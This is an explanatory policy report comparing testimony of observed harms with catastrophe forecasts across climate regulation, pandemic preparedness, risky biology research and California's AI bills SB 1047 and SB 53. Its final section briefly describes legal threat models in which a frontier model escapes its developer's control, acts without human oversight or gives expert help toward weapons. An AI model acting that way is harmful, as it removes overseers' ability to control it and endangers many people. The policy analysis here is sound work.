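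EPA (2016) summarises the 2007 ruling as holding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the agency had to decide whether cars contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Because Congress worded the test this way, the decision required a forecast.

### The 2009 endangerment finding

EPA answered two years later in its *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases Under Section 202(a)* (2009). The agency relied mainly on research reviews by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. It found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and that American vehicles contribute to the danger because they produce about 4% of the world's emissions and 23% of the country's.

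The agency cited both harms that had already begun and harms it expected. Rising seas were already making storm floods more likely on some coasts, and wildfires had increased. The agency expected more smog, more deaths in heatwaves and less reliable water supplies. It put little weight on allergies and the spread of disease, where the evidence was thinner. It also acknowledged that warming would prevent some deaths from cold and might help some crops for a few decades.

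EPA did not set a minimum probability. On hurricanes, it wrote that even a low probability of more destructive storms was enough to support a finding that coastal communities were in danger. This is the closest the agency came to accepting an argument like the forecaster's, which relies on a small chance of a very large harm. But it never had to rest its case on that argument, because it could also cite measured sea-level rise.

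Personal testimony played a small part. EPA received more than 380,000 comments. Roughly 370,000 were copies or near-copies from mass campaigns, and about two-thirds of those supported the finding. The agency sorted all the comments by argument and replied in 11 volumes.

Opponents then asked the agency to reconsider, and EPA (2010) refused, calling the science "robust, voluminous, and compelling". Industry groups went to court, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected their challenge in 2012, according to *Upholding EPA's Global Warming Endangerment Finding* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that took part in the case. In 2013, the Supreme Court turned down an attempt to overturn that ruling.

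### The repeal

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the finding. EPA proposed to rescind it that August, arguing in part that the science was too uncertain. To support that argument, EPA drew on a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

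The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), does not depend on the report or on any new finding about climate science. EPA gave three main reasons instead:

- "Air pollution" in this part of the Clean Air Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure.
- A question with such large economic effects belongs to Congress, which never clearly gave it to the agency.
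- Regulating vehicles is futile. Even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be only 0.037°C cooler in 2100 and the sea 1.4 cm lower.

Some history supports the second reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that Congress has paid for climate research since the late 1970s without directing agencies to issue rules that cut greenhouse gases. But the Act defines an air pollutant to include any substance that enters the air, and the Supreme Court had already applied that definition to carbon dioxide.

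The futility argument itself relies on a climate forecast. EPA ran a climate model, accepted it as valid for the purpose, and concluded that the benefit was too small to matter because the global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. That comparison is weak because year-to-year changes cancel out, while a permanent rise of 0.037°C does not. A better argument is that the benefit is too small to justify the cost, which depends on how much a tiny improvement shared by billions of people is worth. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a partial remedy is no remedy, but it was deciding who may sue, not whether a rule is worth its cost.

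At least 24 states have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) also lists ten cities and five counties. Health and environmental groups and 18 young people have sued separately. In April 2026, states and environmental groups asked EPA to reconsider because it had produced its futility modelling after the comment period closed. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), Menton, a critic of the challengers, quotes a July motion asking the court to pause the case over the same complaint. The court had still not set dates for the main arguments by mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

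The government has also taken a position that is hard to reconcile with the repeal. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for damages, and the Justice Department backs the companies, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court scheduled the argument for October 5, 2026. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggests that the case may be why a similar repeal for power plants had been waiting at the White House since May.

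### The price of a tonne

The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate, in dollars, of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Economists run a climate model with and without some extra emissions and compare the temperature and sea level in each future year. They estimate the deaths, lost crops and property damage these differences would cause, price them, and divide by the number of extra tonnes. Finally they *discount* the total, counting a dollar of future damage as less than a dollar today.

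The value placed on future damage depends heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at a rate of 2% a year, $52 at 3% and just over $1 at 7%. In 2023 EPA chose a central estimate of $190 a tonne of carbon dioxide, using a rate of about 2%. The Biden administration had earlier used $51. The first Trump administration, which counted only damage inside the United States and used higher rates, estimated about $1 to $7.

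The 2026 repeal shows how much such a number can matter. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA expected the repeal to add 8,300 million tonnes of emissions by 2055. EPA put the overall result, in four scenarios, between a loss of $180 billion and a gain of $920 billion, without giving climate damage a dollar value. At $190 a tonne the missing damage would be:

8.3 billion tonnes × $190 = about $1.6 trillion

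That would turn even the best scenario into a loss. At $51 a tonne, the damage would be about $420 billion and the best scenario would still be a gain. It breaks even at roughly $111 a tonne. The calculation is rough because it treats a tonne emitted in 2050 like one emitted in 2027 and mixes dollars from different years.

The order that started the review of the endangerment finding also disbanded the group of agencies that set the social cost of carbon. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Some states still use their own figures.

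The economist Martin Weitzman worried that the models neglect a small chance of ruinous warming. Robert Pindyck, another economist, has argued that their estimates of damage at high temperatures have almost no basis in theory or data, and that their precise-looking output misleads people, but he still favours a price on carbon. An agency that leaves the damage out of its calculation gets the same total as one that values it at zero, and nobody in this dispute has much evidence that it is zero. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, made this objection in 2008, when it told the Department of Transportation that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero".

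### Young Montanans and older Swiss women

As the effects of warming became easier to notice, people began to testify about them in court. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as mines and power plants. They relied on the state constitution's guarantee of "a clean and healthful environment". At the trial in June 2023, Rikki Held described a wildfire that cut off electricity to her family's ranch and left them struggling to get water to their cattle. Others spoke of smoke and asthma. Scientists then explained how warming affects fire and snow in Montana and what further effects they expected, while the state called no climate scientist.

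The judge ruled for the young people, and Montana's supreme court upheld the decision six to one in December 2024. The state lost on its argument that its emissions were too small to matter, which is similar to the argument EPA later made about vehicles. Federal courts have been less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit accepted in 2020 that young plaintiffs had suffered injuries but held that judges had no power to order the national climate plan the plaintiffs wanted.

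In April 2024, in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights turned away four women who had described how heatwaves affected their health and daily lives, but upheld a claim that leaned heavily on the IPCC's reports. The four had brought the case with an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. The court held that an individual must show unusually intense exposure and a pressing need for protection, since otherwise almost anyone could sue over the climate. It let the association sue on behalf of people at risk, without proof that each member had suffered harm, and ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. The country had no budget for its remaining emissions and had missed its own target for 2020. Both houses of the Swiss parliament later declared that the country was already doing enough.

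In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an opinion that law students in the Pacific islands had campaigned for. The judges held unanimously that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a country that breaches this duty may owe compensation. The opinion is advisory, so it is not directly binding. A country seeking compensation would also have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another country's wrongful conduct and its own damage. This raises the scientific questions of whether climate change caused a particular event and how much of the damage traces back to a particular country.

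### Linking one flood to a general forecast

*Event attribution* deals with the first of these questions. Researchers estimate the yearly chance of an event like the one that happened, *p*₁, and the chance it would have had without human-caused warming, *p*₀. They get *p*₁ from weather records and climate models, and *p*₀ by running the models without the extra greenhouse gases or by extending the records back to a cooler climate. Then they calculate a risk ratio and an attributable fraction:

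risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

attributable fraction = 1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁

Suppose warming has raised a town's yearly chance of a certain kind of heatwave from 1% to 5%. The risk ratio is 5 and the attributable fraction is 80%, which means that over many years, four out of five such heatwaves would not have happened without the warming. It doesn't mean that warming supplied 80% of the heat on any given day.

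In July 2021, floods killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, estimated that warming had made such heavy rain between 1.2 and 9 times as likely, so the fraction of the risk attributable to warming could be anything from 17% to 89%. Someone who lost a house could testify precisely about the water and the damage, but a court that asked whether the flood was more likely than not due to warming would want a fraction above 50%, and the estimate includes values both below and above that.

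Results for heat are usually much clearer. In 2025, Yann Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves and found that about a quarter would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Droughts and small, violent storms are harder to attribute, and the result can change with the area and number of days researchers choose. Nobody can observe *p*₀ directly either, so attribution relies on much of the same physics as the forecasts.

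### Does living through extreme weather change minds?

If Weber is right that statistics about the climate cause little worry, people who have been through a flood or a fire should care more about climate change. Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on this question in 2019 and found mixed evidence, including some that local temperatures and extreme events weakly affect opinion. The papers were hard to compare because they measured weather and opinion in so many different ways.

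Politics explains some of the mixture. In a 2020 study of Californian ballot measures, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that support for environmental proposals rose by five or six percentage points within five kilometres of a recent wildfire. Nearly all of the increase came from areas that voted Democratic, while support hardly changed in Republican areas that had the same fires.

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues compared more than 70,000 people in 68 countries in 2025. For most kinds of extreme weather, the number of people exposed in a country did not predict support for climate policy. Support was higher among people who believed that climate change had affected the weather where they lived. Support may partly cause that belief, since someone who already wants climate policy will be quicker to attribute a storm to climate change.

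People also get used to unusual weather. Frances Moore and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans on Twitter judged whether temperatures were remarkable by comparing them with roughly the previous two to eight years, so a town can warm for decades without its weather ever seeming strange to the people who live there.

### What carries over to other forecasts

Climate forecasters had advantages the committee's forecaster lacks. They could check their predictions against measured temperatures every year, and they could predict further warming from the same physics that explains past warming. The harm also came gradually, so a state could show a court its shrinking coast long before the worst losses. The catastrophe the committee's forecaster predicts may come without such early signs.

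Some of the methods could still be useful elsewhere. A regulator can ask any forecaster to state confidence separately from probability, and to say what would happen under different policies instead of giving one figure. It can also ask a panel to review all the research before it hears individual witnesses. But the IPCC works well because it has thousands of studies to review, and a panel on a danger with few studies would mostly be collecting opinions.

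The collapse of a major ice sheet is a fairer comparison with the forecaster's catastrophe than gradual warming. It has never happened in recorded history, and scientists disagree about how likely it is and how fast it would happen. No American court has had to decide whether such a danger alone would justify limits on car emissions.

Even with measured trends to draw on, 11 years passed between the petition to EPA and the first limits. The limits could still help after that delay because warming builds up over decades. But if a technology becomes much more powerful every year, a regulator could lose most of its chance to prevent harm during a delay that long.

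## What happened when governments prepared for pandemics not yet seen?

A new influenza virus can spread around the world in a few months, so health officials cannot wait for the decades of measurements that climate regulators had. In 1976, American officials vaccinated 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. This was a *false positive*, meaning action against a danger that was not real. Before COVID-19 they made the opposite error, a *false negative*, by failing to act against a real danger.

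### The soldiers at Fort Dix

In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the 1976 swine flu programme for the cabinet secretary who inherited it. That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, came down with influenza, and one died after an overnight march. The CDC, the federal disease agency, found a swine virus in him and three others. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. People under 50 had no antibodies against the swine virus.

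Investigators counted 13 cases at Fort Dix, and blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. It had clearly passed from person to person there, but nobody could find it spreading between people anywhere else in the world, even in the surrounding towns.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10, 1976. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of giving it to people, but got no answer. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asked for enough vaccine for all 213 million Americans.

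When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked what the probability was, an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that this had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. That same day, five days after the advisers met, he described the outcome as certain, writing to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have had the same figure in mind for the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each chance were 2% and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in 2,500.

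President Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself. On March 24 he met a group that included the rival vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, but not Alexander, and asked for a show of hands. Everyone raised a hand, and Ford announced the programme that afternoon. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to hold off on injections until they were sure the threat was real.

Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to give a number, because they thought a subjective figure would be unscientific and mislead the public. But "unknown" misled Mathews more than "somewhere between 2% and 20%" would have.

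### Two alarms about the vaccine

Injections began on October 1. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. The same kind of coincidence later persuaded some parents that a vaccine had caused their children's autism. Investigators cleared the vaccine, and the states began to resume vaccination.

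In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that spreads up the body and is occasionally fatal. The doctor had just heard about the possible link on an educational cassette. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's vaccination programme, rang the CDC, but the doctor he spoke to showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature anyway, found earlier reports, and within a week learned of three more patients. The CDC then surveyed neurologists in 11 states, and the government suspended the programme on December 16.

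By January, officials estimated that vaccination had made the syndrome 11 times as likely. But a vaccinated person's risk was only about one in 105,000, and the risk of death was one in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that meant roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The attributable fraction, which climate scientists use for heatwaves, is 1 − 1/11, or about 91%, so a vaccinated patient could argue that the injection was much more likely than not to have caused the illness. About 4,000 people filed claims against the federal government, which had taken over the manufacturers' liability.

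Only one further case of swine flu that autumn had no direct link to pigs, so nobody could say that the programme had saved them from the disease. People harmed by the programme, however, could testify about what had happened to them.

### Was it wrong to act?

The programme's bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision to run it was unreasonable, though many people remember it as a fiasco. Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's advisers, described the advisers' reasoning as a table with four boxes, covering each combination of programme or no programme and pandemic or no pandemic. Public health suffered only in the box with a pandemic and no programme. The table leaves out any harm the vaccine itself might do.

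Even counting that harm, Ford's plan to vaccinate everyone could still have saved more lives on average than doing nothing, if the vaccine worked reasonably well. The fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of a similar one gives an expected toll of 2,000 deaths. At the rates officials found later, vaccinating all 213 million people would have been followed by about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including about 110 deaths.

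But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited, as Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred. They suggest a trigger for injections that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer's staff had rejected waiting because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and air travellers could have carried the virus across the country by then. This objection was serious, since even the programme's leading sceptics thought planning and vaccination would have taken up to two months. Still, in March manufacturers needed a decision only about production. By October a whole summer had passed without another outbreak, and officials would have had a much better idea of whether to start injecting people.

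A regulator facing any unprecedented harm could ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. Experts don't have to agree on a probability for the regulator to ask this.

### The warnings before COVID-19

According to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), officials and experts had warned for decades that poor planning would hamper the response to a new disease. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people, though it could not predict when. COVID-19 was the kind of disaster the board had described, and the WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

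A month earlier, the US health department had rehearsed its response to a pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. According to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019), the main part ran from August 13 to 16 and simulated an H7N9 influenza that spreads easily between people. In the scenario, HuffPost reported, tourists carried the virus out of China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. A draft assessment concluded that the country was unprepared, but the administration did little to act on many of the lessons.

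The most prominent ranking of preparedness, the Global Health Security Index, was far more flattering. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two other organisations published it in October 2019, and it placed the United States first of 195 countries and Britain second.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Earlier SARS or MERS outbreak | Recorded COVID-19 deaths per million by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
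| United States | 1 | Few cases | about 1,050 |
| Britain | 2 | Few cases | about 1,100 |
| Canada | 5 | SARS | about 410 |
| South Korea | 9 | MERS | about 18 |
| Singapore | 24 | SARS | about 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | Few cases | about 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | SARS | under 1 |

The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories, plans and laws, rather than whether its leaders would use them or its people would cooperate. A single score also hid weaknesses, such as the United States ranking 175th for access to healthcare. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death, but countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

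The scores may have some value. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found that after adjusting for differences in age and in the undercounting of deaths, higher-scoring countries had fewer excess deaths. So capacity probably helps on average, but it was a poor guide to how any particular government would behave.

### Panic and neglect

Governments tend to spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back when it ends. After Ebola reached the United States in 2014, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. Some of that money went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. When Zika arrived in 2016 and Congress delayed funding, the White House took $589 million from other accounts, mostly unspent Ebola money.

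Routine budgets, by contrast, shrank. Trust for America's Health, a public health charity, reports that federal grants to help state health departments prepare for emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002, just after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2019. Similar grants for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to $265 million in 2019. The cuts were larger after adjusting for inflation. Even after COVID-19 struck, Congress did not provide the roughly $82 billion over five years that President Biden requested in 2022 to prepare for future pandemics.

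Voters' preference for relief over preparedness probably explains much of this. The pattern is also wasteful, because a health department can buy masks with emergency money but has little reason to hire and train permanent staff with a grant that will soon run out.

### Did SARS and MERS make places better prepared?

SARS killed about 800 people in 2003, mostly in East Asia, and MERS killed 38 in South Korea in 2015. Both diseases come from coronaviruses related to the one that causes COVID-19. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, and officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. After MERS, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could quickly approve new tests in an emergency, and they approved the first COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020.

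Experience therefore seems to have helped, at least where governments turned it into laws and institutions. But there are too few such places to be sure, and they differ from Europe and America in many other ways. New Zealand, which had not had a large earlier outbreak, did as well as Singapore. After Toronto's SARS outbreak killed 44 people, Ontario bought a large emergency stockpile, but the province's auditor reported in 2017 that more than 80% of it had expired.

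Lessons from one disease can also be wrong for the next. People with SARS mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, while people with COVID-19 often spread it before they had symptoms. Early in 2020, Singapore told healthy people not to wear masks, then reversed the advice in April. Hong Kong contained COVID-19 for two years, but many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant began spreading widely there in early 2022, and for a time its death rate was among the highest in the world.

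Planning for a forecast can narrow people's thinking in the same way. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planners focused on influenza and gave too little thought to preventing a virus from spreading at all.

### Research that could start a pandemic

Some experiments give a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can learn what to watch for in nature. The altered microbe might escape from the lab. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic, but no altered microbe is known to have caused a pandemic.

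In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. That year, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a dangerous, easily spread influenza virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the best-known experiments, replied that an accident that started a pandemic was likely to happen in his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Their lower estimate was more than three million times his. The three scientists disagreed about how to count accidents and how much Fouchier's precautions reduced them, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty.

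The government asked an expert advisory board to settle the policy, commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits, and held public meetings. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a stricter one the day before.

The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, including making a microbe more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, if this could seriously harm society. It sets no numerical threshold for "substantial risk". An independent board will review borderline projects and normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. Projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain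 suspended until the review system exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which is due by January 2027.

The policy is based on what might happen, so a ban does not require testimony from an injured person. Federal law also exempts grants from the usual duty to invite public comments. Universities must set up review panels of at least five scientists, and the U.S. Government encourages them to include local residents, who would be among the first to catch an escaped virus.

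Scientists have objected that the ban could itself cause harm. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which argues that shutting down broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. It also quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict. If the ban delays a treatment, the patients who needed it may never know, so they are unlikely to testify about the harm, much like the victims of a pandemic that has not happened.

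### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use just one. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it does not exist but that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to try to make mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes their warning and the international discussion that followed. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their normal defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not attack it either.

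No mirror organism existed, so there were no injuries or near misses to count. The evidence came from what biologists know about immunity and from experiments on individual mirror molecules. But some of the people warning about the danger knew the research from doing it. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. A warning like this deserves extra weight because the people giving it had something to lose if others believed them.

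The 2026 American policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research it will not fund. The policy came 19 months after the scientists' warning, while the first limits on cars came 11 years after the petition on greenhouse gases. Mirror life is easier to stop because no industry or customer depends on it. When a precaution disrupts so little, a government can reasonably accept a lower *evidentiary threshold*, the strength of evidence of a harm needed to justify a given action.

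A wider ban would do more harm to useful research. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide where useful chemistry ends and dangerous biology begins. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want a ban and others want at least heavy restrictions. The American policy covers only research linked to federal money, so a laboratory abroad or with a private backer could still go ahead.

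### An agreement waiting for its annex

Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, but it cannot open for signature until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would make part of their vaccines, tests and drugs available to the WHO. The new target for finishing the annex is the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

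Many poorer countries waited months for COVID-19 vaccines while richer ones bought up the supply. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in 2021, other countries responded with travel bans. Governments that remember this want a firm promise of vaccines before they share pathogen samples.

The negotiators also have to cover diseases no one has seen. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that they were still discussing in September what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft covered any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. It also included notes about adding a list of examples and possibly excluding influenza. A list would make the duty to share clearer, but it would not include a new virus, so the general definition matters more for an unprecedented harm.

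In the same month, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reported that one of the agreement's original architects had warned about further delay. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two more weeks of negotiation, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said that countries had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

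### Can exercises replace experience?

An exercise lets officials experience a small part of a disaster that has not happened. Government Technology reported that dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part in the Crimson Contagion exercise, and that many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19 less than a year later. In the scenario, officials had done too little testing to know how many people had caught the virus, as happened in early 2020. An official who has taken part in such an exercise can tell a legislature from experience where the plan failed.

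An official who takes part in a pandemic exercise can report only on the disaster its designers imagined. Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza pandemic, for which the world already had vaccine factories and antiviral drugs. An exercise can also reveal a shortage of masks more reliably than it can show whether a president will listen to bad news or people will stay at home, because nobody in it dies or loses a business.

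GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) found that four federal departments and other agencies in the United States had developed a range of plans for major biological incidents. The larger problem is learning from emergencies and exercises afterwards. According to the National Academies, several American agencies require a report after each one, but there is no standard way to write it, and fear of legal liability discourages candour.

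Findings from preparedness exercises are easier to ignore when they are secret. A Connecticut newspaper obtained a copy of the Crimson Contagion document that was for internal government use only. The cover sheet of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) shows that someone requested it in May 2020 and the department released it in September, when about 200,000 Americans had died of COVID-19. If the department had published its findings in 2019 and named an official and a deadline for fixing each problem, legislators could at least have asked why the work was late.

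## How have AI rules weighed reported harms against predicted catastrophes?

Between 2024 and 2026, California's legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom bills to prevent AI catastrophes that experts had predicted. They also sent him bills to protect children from chatbots, after parents had described what happened to their own children. Because the same governor decided on all of these bills, it is easier to compare how forecasts and testimony fared.

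### The veto of SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, dealt with *frontier models*, the largest and most capable AI models. It covered those that cost more than $100 million to train and needed at least 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down completely and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. For a first offence, the state could have fined them up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or about $10 million for a $100 million model.

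No AI model had caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill described. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed, which dealt with "specific, known risks". Casper and colleagues cite the veto as an example of officials opposing a rule because nobody has yet observed the harm, which is only partly fair. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which would itself be a forecast.

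Newsom's more specific objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might prove just as dangerous, while a large one might do only routine work. His claim about small models was also a prediction, since none had caused a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's office denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that the companies acknowledged the risks. Newsom did not say how much evidence would have been enough, so the bill's supporters faced the same difficulty as Russell Alexander in 1976, when he asked what would change the swine flu plan and got no answer.

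### Evidence of harms nobody has observed

Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a report on how California should regulate AI. One was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had earlier found that agencies accept more suggestions from sophisticated comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence-based policy should draw on observed harms as well as historical comparisons, simulations and *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

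That example makes the problem look easier than it is. Physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape control. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

The report's historical comparisons are more useful. In 1976, researchers documented 339 computer crimes and suggested ways to make computers more secure. Twelve years later, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change. The report draws similar lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies privately confirmed a danger and publicly cast doubt on it.

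In all three cases, however, the warnings were right. The report has no comparable study of a false alarm, such as the one that led to the 1976 vaccination campaign, so its historical cases can show why early action is sometimes worthwhile but not how often early warnings are wrong.

Following an international scientific review, Bommasani and colleagues divide AI's risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent have clearly harmed people. For biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses, the evidence was unclear but growing. In the nine months since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Experts still disagreed widely about what this meant, with some thinking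 that society-wide harm was decades away and others that it could come within months.

The report therefore recommends rules that would give the state more evidence, such as disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

### SB 53 and the incidents it leaves out

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

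- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The law requires only that a risk be foreseeable and material, and it sets no minimum probability, so it can apply to harms that have never happened.

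SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, and to follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't set a standard for the plan. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

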